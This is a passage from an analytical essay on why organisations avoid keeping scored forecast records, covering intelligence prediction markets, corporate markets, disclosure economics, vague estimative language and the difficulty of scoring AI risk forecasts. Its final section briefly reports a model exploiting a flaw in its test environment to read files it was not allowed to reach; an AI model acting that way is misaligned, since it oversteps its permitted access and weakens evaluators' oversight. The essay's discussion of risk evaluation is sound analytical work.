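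One interviewee who described a lack of interest said that most important decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another complained that the tools were meant to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". An analyst who had never used the forecasts assumed that the people making them were bored and "did not have an actual job." Many interviewees believed that one senior supporter could change this. For example, if a few forecasts appeared in the president's daily briefing, other offices would want theirs there too.

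The sample was small and far from random. The researchers approached people they knew through forecasting projects or academic work, and some of them suggested colleagues. All 25 participants already knew about the platforms, so they were probably more sympathetic to them than the average analyst. Their answers were also impressions, which may be wrong. The order of the top three explanations depends on three people's answers, but the gap between the top three and the bottom two is too large to dismiss.

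The wording of the main question also matters. Respondents were asked how to make new forecasting initiatives permanent, but not directly why the old one had closed. That wording naturally leads people to talk about sponsors and incentives, and makes them less likely to say that the market deserved to close. Horowitz, one of the three researchers, had himself worked on the Good Judgment Project.

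### Whether the market beat ordinary reports

Analysts had little reason to consult the market if it was no more accurate than their agencies' own reports. The main evidence that it was more accurate comes from a 2018 study by Stastny and Lehner, who drew 99 questions from finished intelligence reports and put them to the market. To get comparable numbers from the reports, they asked five analysts who had not written them to read each one and state the probability it implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to what happened than the analysts' readings of the reports, on a scale from 0 to 1.

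Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, objects to the way the study inferred those probabilities. Before opening a report, each reader had given a personal forecast on the same question, and would have found it hard to set that number aside. Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, reanalysed the data and calculated these scores:

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
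|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before the report | 0.194 |
| Forecasts that readers inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred forecasts, updated with newer information | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, updated at the end | 0.150 |

Working alone, the readers did about as well as the market. Their final forecasts may have been slightly better, but the difference could be chance, and by then they had newer information as well as the report. If the reports were as poor as the inferred forecasts suggest, it is odd that the readers did better without them. The scores were more likely poor because the readers found it hard to extract one number from a whole document.

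Mandel also found that the less accurate a reader's own forecasts were, the less accurate that reader made the reports look. The correlation between the two sets of average scores was 0.98. This is suggestive, but there were only five readers, and they did not all answer the same questions. A reader who happened to get hard questions would have scored badly on both measures.

Even a sound comparison would not have shown that trading caused any difference in accuracy, because the market's traders chose which questions to answer and when, while analysts usually have to answer whatever question they are given. Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way, but adds that the agencies seldom allow such tests. The study leaves open whether the market was more accurate than the reports, so those who ignored the market may not have lost much.

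Better evidence might not have saved it. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that intelligence agencies adopted many of their training techniques and judgment aids because prestigious insiders endorsed them, without systematic tests of whether they worked. An organisation that chooses its methods this way is unlikely to keep one because it has a good Brier score.

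### Arguments against scoring intelligence estimates

The comparison was awkward because the agencies had never scored their own reports. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer several arguments that such scoring is impossible or unwise.

One objection to tracking accuracy is that every intelligence question is unique, so patterns across questions mean nothing. Supporters of tracking reply that its purpose is to judge the forecasters, and that unique questions make this more necessary. If the same questions recurred, an agency could take its probabilities from past results and would not need anyone's judgment.

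Another objection, which has some force, is that no scoring rule is fair because some subjects are harder to predict than others. Nobody can expect to average better than 0.25 when forecasting coin tosses, but someone who forecasts whether the top card of a shuffled pack is an ace can expect a better average, 0.071, with no more skill. (The article gives 0.077, which is the probability of an ace; the expected score is 1/13 × 12/13.) Friedman and Zeckhauser would therefore compare only analysts who work on similar subjects, just as nobody compares the survival rates of heart patients and orthopaedic patients.

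Scoring also takes work. In 1969 the intelligence official Abbot Smith wrote that scoring nearly twenty years of national estimates would mean checking at least 25,000 judgments. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that four people could keep up if each checked one judgment a day. They would fall slightly behind, because 25,000 judgments over twenty years is 1,250 a year, and four people working 250 days a year would check 1,000. A fifth person would make up the difference at little cost to an intelligence service.

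The remaining worry is that scores would harm the agencies and their staff. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that critics already judge the agencies, mainly by their failures. Members of Congress attacked the agencies for not foreseeing the Arab uprisings of 2011, and the agencies had no systematic record of better predictions to cite in reply. An analyst who is usually right but gets one important question wrong also has no such record to cite.

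A scored record can show that a failure was unusual, but Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that critics would pay attention to an average. A Brier score penalizes overprediction and underprediction equally, but the public is usually angrier about a disaster that nobody predicted. They write that analysts "who were only wrong once and missed World War III" should not expect acclaim.

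A Canadian study shows that ordinary intelligence work can be scored for accuracy. Mandel and his colleague Alan Barnes collected 2,897 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and scored 1,943 of them, or 67%. The analysts did well on both calibration and discrimination. More than half of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

Tetlock and Mellers suspect that many of the questions were easy. The forecasts covered less than six months in 59% of cases and less than a year in 96%. Experts rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so with the benefit of hindsight. Neither Tetlock and Mellers in their article nor Mandel in a later commentary says whether the Canadians kept scoring their forecasts. So although the study is good evidence that an agency can score its estimates, it doesn't show whether an agency will keep doing so.

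### Google, Ford and Koch

Many companies have also run prediction markets. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, lists more than 25 well-known organisations that have tried them, including Boeing and Yandex. The best data come from Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), a study of the markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials.

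Google ran markets in which all its employees could bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as a launch date or a target number of Gmail users. The markets covered more than 60% of those goals. Ford asked selected staff to predict weekly car sales and how focus groups would react to new features. Koch invited 58 employees to bet on commodity prices, the economy and politics, and 57 took part.

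Ford's market predicted sales with a mean squared error 25% lower than the company's expert forecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten. The markets at Google and Koch also outperformed experts, but those experts had only set the ranges or thresholds for the bets and may not have tried very hard.

Google's traders were too optimistic about the company, and Ford's were too optimistic about new features. Google's markets and Ford's sales market also overreacted to news. In those markets, the errors had disappeared by the end of the data because experienced traders bet against them and less skilled traders gradually dropped out.

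Managers sometimes paid attention to their companies' prediction markets. After Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, one of its leaders told a company meeting that the market had predicted this, and joked about the staff's "lack of brown-nosing". The company changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter. Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner from future models because of trading in its prediction market.

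Google's prediction markets drew many traders and influenced at least one decision, but they still depended on a few enthusiasts. According to Yagudin and colleagues, they stopped after their main advocates left the company, though Google later started a new one. Hewlett-Packard's market, an earlier experiment with academics from Caltech, seems to have ended when the collaboration did. Koch's market was still running in 2013, more than five years after it began.

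### Poor value or fear of the scores

In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, Michael Story (mwstory), a professional forecaster and veteran of the Good Judgment Project, says he nearly always advises organisations against them. Forecasters want questions with clear answers, such as whether North Korea will fire a missile more than 900 miles by a certain date, but leaders want to know how worried they should be about North Korea and what to do about it. Making a question clearer may therefore make it less useful to leaders.

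Story adds that a system that only answers questions cannot warn anyone about a danger nobody thought to ask about. Running one also usually costs at least six figures, because someone has to write and check the questions, maintain the software and keep people interested. Few employees enjoy forecasting, so a small organisation soon runs short of participants. A tournament does show which people forecast well, and an organisation could then simply ask those people for advice.

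Yagudin and colleagues, writing for a lending company that was considering a prediction market, also advised against one in most cases. In their example, 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a single market, which would cost $1,000 to $40,000 in staff time alone. They roughly estimate that all of Google's markets cost $1.5 million in wages, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million.

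A forecast repays such costs only if it changes a decision. Suppose a company can spend $100,000 to protect itself fully against a missed deadline that would cost it $1 million. It should pay if the chance of missing the deadline is above 10%. If managers think the chance is 30% and the market's estimate is 45%, they will pay either way, so the forecast is worth nothing to them. If the market's estimate is 5% and correct, they can skip the protection and accept an expected loss of $50,000, which saves them $50,000 on average. But if only one question in twenty leads to such a saving, the market saves an average of $2,500 per question. If running it costs more than that, the company loses money even if the market is far more accurate than its experts.

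The rival explanation is that managers don't want the scores. Yagudin and colleagues quote the economist Robin Hanson, a leading advocate of prediction markets, who thinks the markets expose motives that people prefer to hide. For instance, the head of a hiring committee may favour a candidate who would be a useful ally, and would not welcome a public forecast of which candidate would do most for the company. In their 2021 article, Ciocca and colleagues partly blamed government officials who feared that forecasting would harm their careers or the standing of subject experts.

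Story calls forecasters' emphasis on politics and ignorance "self-serving". Enthusiastic leaders often ask for advice on setting up a market, and the answer is still usually no. Cost can therefore be a sufficient reason to decline. But this is little evidence of how common fear is, because leaders who feel threatened by forecasts are unlikely to ask a forecaster for help. Everyone in this argument also has a commercial interest, since Story's organisation sells briefings by panels of forecasters, and Yagudin and colleagues run a forecasting consultancy.

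If fear were the main reason companies close prediction markets, markets on a company's own projects should close sooner than markets on outside events. Google's market on its own goals did close, while Koch's market on prices and politics was still running after five years. But Koch's market also had a senior manager's support and hand-picked traders, so comparing the two can't show whether fear was the main reason.

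Lack of demand and the lack of an owner explain the intelligence market's lapse better than fear does. Samotin and colleagues describe the handovers and the small number of citations, whereas the evidence for fear is mostly a few interviewees' guesses about other people. Fear and lack of demand can overlap, because a forecast is no use to an organisation whose managers refuse to let it influence them, whatever their reason.

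Cost is also a much stronger argument against starting a market than against scoring predictions an organisation already makes. An agency that scores its own reports doesn't need prizes, trading software or a crowd of volunteers, and its analysts have already chosen questions that somebody wanted answered. It still has to word its predictions precisely and pay someone to check them, and a reorganisation could eliminate that person's job as easily as it did the prediction market.

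### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

Britain's government launched a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in 2020. It uses prediction polls and ranks people by accuracy, but offers no other prize. By April 2021 it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries, and by November it had 19,000 forecasts. Ciocca and colleagues regard it as a possible model for the United States, mainly because so many people used it. But the American market also averaged about 19,000 forecasts a year over the decade it ran, and it still closed. A permanent budget and officials who use the forecasts would be better signs that Cosmic Bazaar will last, but Ciocca and colleagues give no figures for either.

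The National Intelligence Council, which had earlier given back the old market, announced in 2021 that it would try again. The new project's first platform, INFER, opened to the public in February 2022 with questions on subjects such as AI and quantum computing. The University of Maryland's intelligence research laboratory ran it with a software company and planned two more platforms for government staff later that year. Ciocca and colleagues wrote in June 2022, so their account does not cover whether those two platforms opened, whether INFER and Cosmic Bazaar outlasted their first sponsors, or whether either is still running in 2026.

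They also asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years, and the average answer was 74%. The report doesn't define "adopted", and the old prediction market would have qualified under a broad definition.

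## Why keeping no record, or a vague one, can pay

Scoring the predictions an organisation already makes need not cost much, but it can still leave the organisation worse off. If critics punish failures more than they reward successes, as Tetlock and Mellers argued they do with intelligence agencies, even an organisation that expects to do well may prefer to keep no record.

### Unequal rewards

Suppose a good record would gain an organisation 1 unit of funding or reputation, and a bad one would lose it 3. If the chance of a good record is p, the expected gain from keeping one is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so an organisation that is 70% sure of doing well can expect to do better by keeping no record. In general, p has to exceed the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. This threshold is 50% when the loss and gain are equal, and 90% when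 the loss is nine times the gain.

If people call a record good only when it is better than most, only about half of all organisations can have a good one. An organisation with no special reason for confidence should therefore put its own chance near 50%, which makes a threshold of 75% hard to reach.

The rewards in this example are invented, and they leave out what the organisation learns. If the lessons from either a good or a bad record are worth another 1, the chance of a good record needed to justify keeping one drops to 50%. Secrecy also helps, because an organisation that publishes only good results loses only if a bad record gets out. Even without counting the lessons, an organisation with an even chance of a good record should keep one as long as a bad one has less than a one-in-three chance of becoming public. The US intelligence agencies could not rely on secrecy, as the Pike Committee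 showed.

The calculation also assumes that outsiders think no worse of an organisation for publishing nothing. Economists have a well-known argument that they should.

### What outsiders infer from silence

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose closed boxes hold up to 100 apples each. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. A box with no label is probably empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, even when it is low. The best sellers disclose, then the best of those left, until only the worst say nothing. Economists call this unravelling. Paul Milgrom published a similar result the same year, according to *Information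 Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026).

If Grossman's argument held for track records, nearly every organisation would publish one. He assumed that buyers can check any statement for free, that they reason correctly, and that they know the seller has the information it could disclose. The last assumption is the weakest for predictions, because many organisations have never scored theirs.

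In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company will earn. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) set out and extend the resulting model in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*. In this model, investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding information from one who has none, so managers with bad news can hide among those with no news.

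To see how well this works for track records, suppose that a share h of organisations hold one. Quality runs evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and has nothing to do with who holds a record. Every organisation wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible, so it publishes only if its record is better than what they assume about a silent organisation. Call that assumed quality t. The silent group has two parts. A share 1 − h have no record, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share h × t hold records below t, and their average is t/2. Outsiders who reason correctly expect the average of the whole group:

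t = [(1 − h)/2 + h t²/2] / [(1 − h) + h t]

This simplifies to h t² + 2(1 − h)t − (1 − h) = 0, and the solution is

t = √(1 − h) / (1 + √(1 − h))

| Share holding records (h) | Cutoff for silence (t) | Publish, of 100 organisations | Hide a record | Have no record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

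Making record-keeping universal weakens the excuse of having no record. When half of organisations hold records, 71 in 100 are silent and most of those have no record to hide, so a poor forecaster can safely stay silent too. When 99% hold records, only ten in 100 are silent and nine of those are hiding a record, so outsiders judge them accordingly. The change has to be large, though, because the number of hidden records rises until three-quarters of organisations hold one, and falls only after that.

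### Whether to start a record at all

The model treats the share of record-holders as fixed, but organisations choose whether to keep a record. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) studies firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If the law makes them disclose whatever they find, they investigate less often, because they can no longer keep quiet about bad news. Consumers learn more of what firms know, but firms know less, and the paper shows that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society.

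If every organisation that holds a track record must publish it, outsiders can infer that a silent one has none and assume it is of average quality, 0.5. Records also show an average quality of 0.5, so keeping one brings no expected gain in reputation. If organisations may hide bad records, one that holds a record is rated at least t, the quality outsiders then assume of silent organisations. Its average gain from having the record is (1 − t)²/2, which is 0.17 when half of organisations hold records and 0.41 when 99% do.

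The gain from keeping a record therefore grows as more firms keep one. Before any firm does, the gain is only 0.125. If keeping a record costs 0.2 on the same scale, no firm has a reason to start, so an industry can remain without records even though every firm would keep one if the others did.

Polinsky and Shavell note that a duty to disclose would do no such harm if the government could also control how much firms find out. Regulators do this to a limited extent. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. By the same reasoning, a duty to publish track records needs to be paired with a duty to keep them.

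Penalties for concealment don't reliably increase disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who may have to pay damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In the model, raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, makes the seller disclose less often, presumably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller says nothing about it.

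### Whether people read silence correctly

These results depend on outsiders drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory game where one player could reveal private information to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the informed players accurately predicted how the others would react, and those who withheld more had expected silence to work.

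Staying silent about a poor record can help an organisation even if only some outsiders misread the silence. Suppose every organisation has a record, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those scoring below some cutoff t don't disclose theirs. If half of outsiders assume that a silent organisation is average, they rate it 0.5, while the rest correctly infer an average of t/2. Under these assumptions, the bottom third of organisations stay silent. If all outsiders reasoned correctly, practically none would. The kind of feedback that helped in the laboratory is scarce when a disaster may be decades away or never come.

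Publishing can also harm the organisation that does it, for example by exposing it to legal risk. If that harm amounts to 0.1 on the same scale, organisations below 0.2 say nothing even when everyone knows they hold records. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which graded 13 AI companies on what they disclose, found that they published less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. The index suggests that capability results help to sell a model while risk results could invite lawsuits. These are test results rather than predictions, but the incentive to publish selectively is the same.

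### Kent's odds and the "poets"

An organisation that has to say something can still say it vaguely. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019), sellers choose how to test their own goods, and simple pass/fail tests tend to take over the market. A pass does not show how narrowly the product passed. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) describe a related fault in AI companies' safety results, which they judged were often too vague to inform policy.

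The best-known attempt to make predictions less vague comes from the CIA. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalled a March 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility" that year. Sherman Kent sat on the board that oversaw such estimates. When the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. The other board members had all agreed to the wording, but when Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

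The attack that Kent had described as "a serious possibility" did not happen. If he had written 65% instead, his Brier score would have been 0.42, where lower is better. The vague phrase let anyone say afterwards that they had meant 20%, for a score of 0.04. If the attack had happened, they could have said 80% and scored 0.04 again.

With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent set out to fix the odds behind the words. They first tried 11 phrases, but decided that intelligence was too inexact for such fine distinctions and settled on five:

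| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

They reserved "possible", used on its own, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. The ranges have small gaps (no phrase covers a 15% chance), but someone could still have used them to score estimates.

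Some of Kent's colleagues pasted the chart on their office walls. Others laughed at it or never bothered to find out what it was. The most determined opponents, whom he called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" to hint at a likelihood when the evidence would not support "probably". They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it.

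He also suspected a less respectable motive, that analysts "consciously or subconsciously" looked for a phrase that sounds definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". An analyst who wrote that something was impossible to estimate could also expect an official reading it to ask what analysts were paid for, and a vague phrase avoided that question. Nobody was scoring the estimates, so analysts can hardly have been vague for fear of a bad score, but their vagueness made the estimates harder for anyone to score later.

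According to the CIA's headnote to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". But Wark's companion survey, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, though much disagreement about other terms. US intelligence estimates eventually adopted the seven standard terms that Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed scoring.

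### Stock analysts' altered records

Even a precise prediction is little use if someone can change it later. Ljungqvist and colleagues examined seven copies of a database that recorded stock analysts' recommendations on a clear five-point scale, from "strong buy" to "strong sell". Comparing each copy with the next, they counted 131,413 deleted records, 74,214 added ones, 23,838 that had lost the analyst's name and 15,828 whose recommendation had changed.

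Thomson Financial, which owned the database, resisted at first. In August 2006 the researchers circulated a draft that reported nearly 20,000 discrepancies, but they withdrew it when the company gave them new information, according to WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data*. When a revised version reached the press in March 2007, Thomson denied any wrongdoing, and its head of research called the study a "hatchet job", according to *Scandal or Goof?*, an article on a financial news site. In May the company began telling selected clients in confidence that errors in handling the data had affected tens of thousands of recommendations.

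Its explanation was a flaw in how the database handled brokers' wording. Brokers word their advice differently, so the database used a table to translate each broker's phrases into the five-point scale. If a clerk overwrote the entry for "market perform" with a new spelling, every old "market perform" from that broker disappeared from the next copy. In September 2001 one broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" recommendations this way. Thomson restored them in November 2002, apparently without telling subscribers, and did not fix the underlying fault until 2007.

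The details mostly support Thomson. Compared with a corrected version, the three earliest copies made the affected recommendations look too optimistic, and the next three made them look too pessimistic. Star analysts had more than their share of the changes in the first two copies and less than their share later. Someone trying to flatter particular analysts would have been more consistent. Even if nobody intended it, the errors made analysts' skill look more lasting than it was, by about a fifth in the 2002 copy.

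The changed recommendations made up only about 6% of the total, but Thomson said it had altered the vast majority of them at brokers' request, to fit their new rating scales. A broker might want this for tidiness, but such changes still let the forecaster revise its own record, which no longer showed what investors had been told.

Ljungqvist and colleagues also suggest that such faults could last because the company had little commercial reason to keep its old data accurate. Most of the demand for such data came from academics, who typically paid reduced fees.

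In a blog post, *The Trouble With Track Records*, Robin Hanson, an advocate of prediction markets, took the changes as edits to make favoured analysts look better. That goes further than the published study does, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. If somebody alters a bet, the person who loses out will complain, but nobody has money at stake in an old forecast. He added that whoever runs a forecasting system can also tilt the results without altering any forecasts, for example by changing how it measures accuracy or by showing favourites the consensus early.

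### Forecasters who protect a reputation

A forecaster can also adjust a prediction before writing it down. A proper scoring rule rewards people for stating what they believe, but critics don't use one. Suppose they treat squared errors as three times worse when an event happens than when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is q and states p faces an expected penalty of 3q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = 3q/(1 + 2q). Someone who believes the chance of a disaster is 10% therefore minimizes the expected penalty by saying 25%. If critics instead treat errors as three times worse when nothing happens, the same person does best by saying a little under 4%. The stated forecast therefore reflects both the forecaster's belief about the danger and how critics treat errors.

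Concern for reputation may also make people slow to change their minds. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models stronger and weaker forecasters who make a forecast and then receive a second piece of evidence. The weaker ones may keep their first forecast even when the new evidence contradicts it. What they hear about a colleague's opinion can change that. If they never hear when the colleague agrees, silence gives them no information. If the colleague is right 80% of the time and they hear about half the agreements, silence is only two-thirds as likely when the first forecast is right as when it is wrong. When they hear about agreement often enough, silence becomes strong enough evidence of a mistake that the weaker forecasters follow the new evidence.

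Scoring forecasts can reveal shading. If forecasters who believed 10% kept saying 25%, events they called 25% likely would happen only about 10% of the time. The records that exist show little of this. Open Philanthropy's staff and the Canadian intelligence analysts were both close to calibrated overall, but they worked in organisations willing to have their forecasts scored. Organisations with the worst shading have the most reason to avoid keeping a record, so these two cases are weak evidence about other organisations. The NASA managers' figure for the Shuttle looks like a clear case of shading, but Feynman could not rule out that they believed it.

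Stock analysts are a harder test because they publish under their own names and depend on employers with their own interests. In the 2002 copy of the database, their average recommendation was 2.11, where 2 means "buy" and 3 means "hold". Investors seem to have made some allowance for these favorable ratings. In the corrected data that Ljungqvist and colleagues used, stocks rose an average of 3.02% over the three days around an upgrade and fell an average of 4.72% around a downgrade. Investors who expect flattery should react more strongly to criticism, though downgrades may also have followed worse news.

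## Why AI risk predictions are hard to score

Predictions of an AI catastrophe are hard to score because the result may not be known for decades, whereas a stock analyst learns within days how the market reacted to a recommendation. In the worst case, nobody will survive to record the result. These obstacles would exist even if nobody feared embarrassment. But they are also convenient excuses for not scoring the smaller predictions behind a company's judgment of the risk, even though most of them apply only to the catastrophe itself.

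### Rare events

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. A year then passes without one. The first forecaster had called that outcome 99% likely and the second 99.9%, so the quiet year favours the second, but only by about 1.009 to 1. These odds multiply with each further quiet year. The number of quiet years it takes to favour 0.1% by 20 to 1, which is reasonably strong evidence, is

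ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 1% from one who puts it at 0.1%. If the true figure is 1%, the second forecaster's expected score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. In any year without a catastrophe, the second forecaster gets the better score.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, because it separates small probabilities more sharply than the Brier score does. This gives forecasters a better incentive but doesn't shorten the wait, because the gap between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the odds calculated above and so takes the same 331 years to build up. Statisticians have found similar limits for extreme events in general.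 *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a result that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast that gets the extremes wrong. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

### Precursor events

A forecaster can get results sooner by predicting a precursor, a less severe and more frequent event expected to precede or accompany the disaster. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that during outside testing the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not meant to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

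Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of at least one such incident in a quarter at 10% and another puts it at 30%. Each quarter without an incident favours the lower figure by 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.29 to 1, so 12 in a row favour it by 20 to 1. That takes three years instead of 331. Each quarter with an incident favours the higher figure by 3 to 1, and a mixed record takes longer to reach 20 to 1 in either direction. On average, reaching it would take five years if 30% is right and about six and a half if 10% is right.

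Scores on precursor forecasts don't test how likely a precursor is to lead to catastrophe. Two forecasters might correctly agree that precursors happen about 0.4 times a year, while one thinks that 1 precursor in 100 leads to catastrophe and the other thinks 1 in 10,000. Their estimates for the catastrophe are then 0.4% and 0.004% a year, and their excellent scores on precursors give no reason to prefer either. It would take about 300 precursors without a catastrophe, or 750 years at that rate, to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

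Karger and colleagues try to narrow the gap with intermediate questions, arranged in a tree where each answer changes the probabilities of the next. In one illustrative tree, the questions are whether AI will pass a demanding programming test by 2030, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The tree implies a 7.4% chance of catastrophe at the outset, which rises to 13.4% if AI passes the programming test and falls to 1.4% if it doesn't. They contrast this with a tree that starts from whether the Red Sox win the World Series, which a forecaster could predict very well without learning anything about AI.

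Question trees are chosen by measuring how far a question's answer would move the average forecast, relative to how much forecasters disagree. This measure shows which questions forecasters believe are informative. If forecasters share a mistaken theory of how a catastrophe would happen, they will agree on the wrong precursors.

Anthropic already uses precursors to judge AI risk, though without numbers. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Changing the rating was sensible, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each incident counted or how many more would change the rating again.

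### Long horizons

Forecasts that reach to 2070 or 2100 can't be checked against outcomes for decades, so Karger and colleagues propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Two teams of forecasters with good records each predict the other team's median answer, which allows them to be scored within days. If the teams cannot coordinate, each team's best way to predict what other careful forecasters will conclude is to study the question carefully. Karger and colleagues report that on questions with known outcomes, this method often produced forecasts as accurate as ordinary ones.

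Without an outcome to check against, however, the method can only show that people understand each other's opinions. Karger and colleagues concede that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have understood the opposing arguments better, or held opinions closer to the majority's.

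A long horizon is a poor reason to keep no record at all, because people who have a view about 2070 usually also have one about next year, which they can write down.

### Disputed definitions

When a prediction is defined so that anyone can check it, the definition often leaves out what people cared about. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and more than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96%. The question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was so diluted that the answer meant little for policy.

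People within a single company can also interpret the same definition differently. Anthropic based its February 2026 judgment about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up and reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The evaluation group METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five never directly answered the question. METR also warned that such follow-ups could push people towards answers that imply less risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

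Ambiguous wording is a real problem, but it is the easiest one to reduce. Anthropic could have tried the question on a few colleagues first and reworded it until they all read it the same way.

### Conditions that fail and warnings that work

Many risk judgments are conditional predictions, such as that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon as long as its filters are running. If the condition fails, which can happen without the forecaster knowing, a scorer has to set the prediction aside. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations with its models. A prediction that assumed working filters would not have applied to those conversations. Someone other than the forecaster should decide whether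 a condition held, because a forecaster could otherwise excuse every wrong prediction by saying the condition had failed.

Warnings are also hard to score because people may act on them. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10% chance if the government does, and the government acts whenever the published forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% then lowers the true chance to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%, so no published forecast can be right. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) points out the danger in the second case, that a reassuring forecast may lead people to take more risks.

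The solution is to publish both probabilities of disaster, 60% without action and 10% with it. Both can be correct, but only one of the two conditions will occur. If a year passes without a disaster, the forecaster can claim that the warning worked, and a sceptic can claim that there was never any danger. Karger and colleagues measure a policy's value as the probability of the disaster without it minus the probability with it, here 50 percentage points. They accept that no outcome can confirm this difference, because we can't observe the same period both with and without the policy.

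Tests of AI models can be repeated, however, so a company can score its predictions about a model's danger and its safeguards separately, without waiting for an attack. The same model can have different safeguards, as Anthropic says is true of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. Before testing, a company could predict a 70% chance that an outside team will extract a specified kind of forbidden answer within 40 hours with the safeguard off, and a 5% chance with it on. Testers then try both. If the team succeeds without the safeguard and fails with it, the Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.0025.

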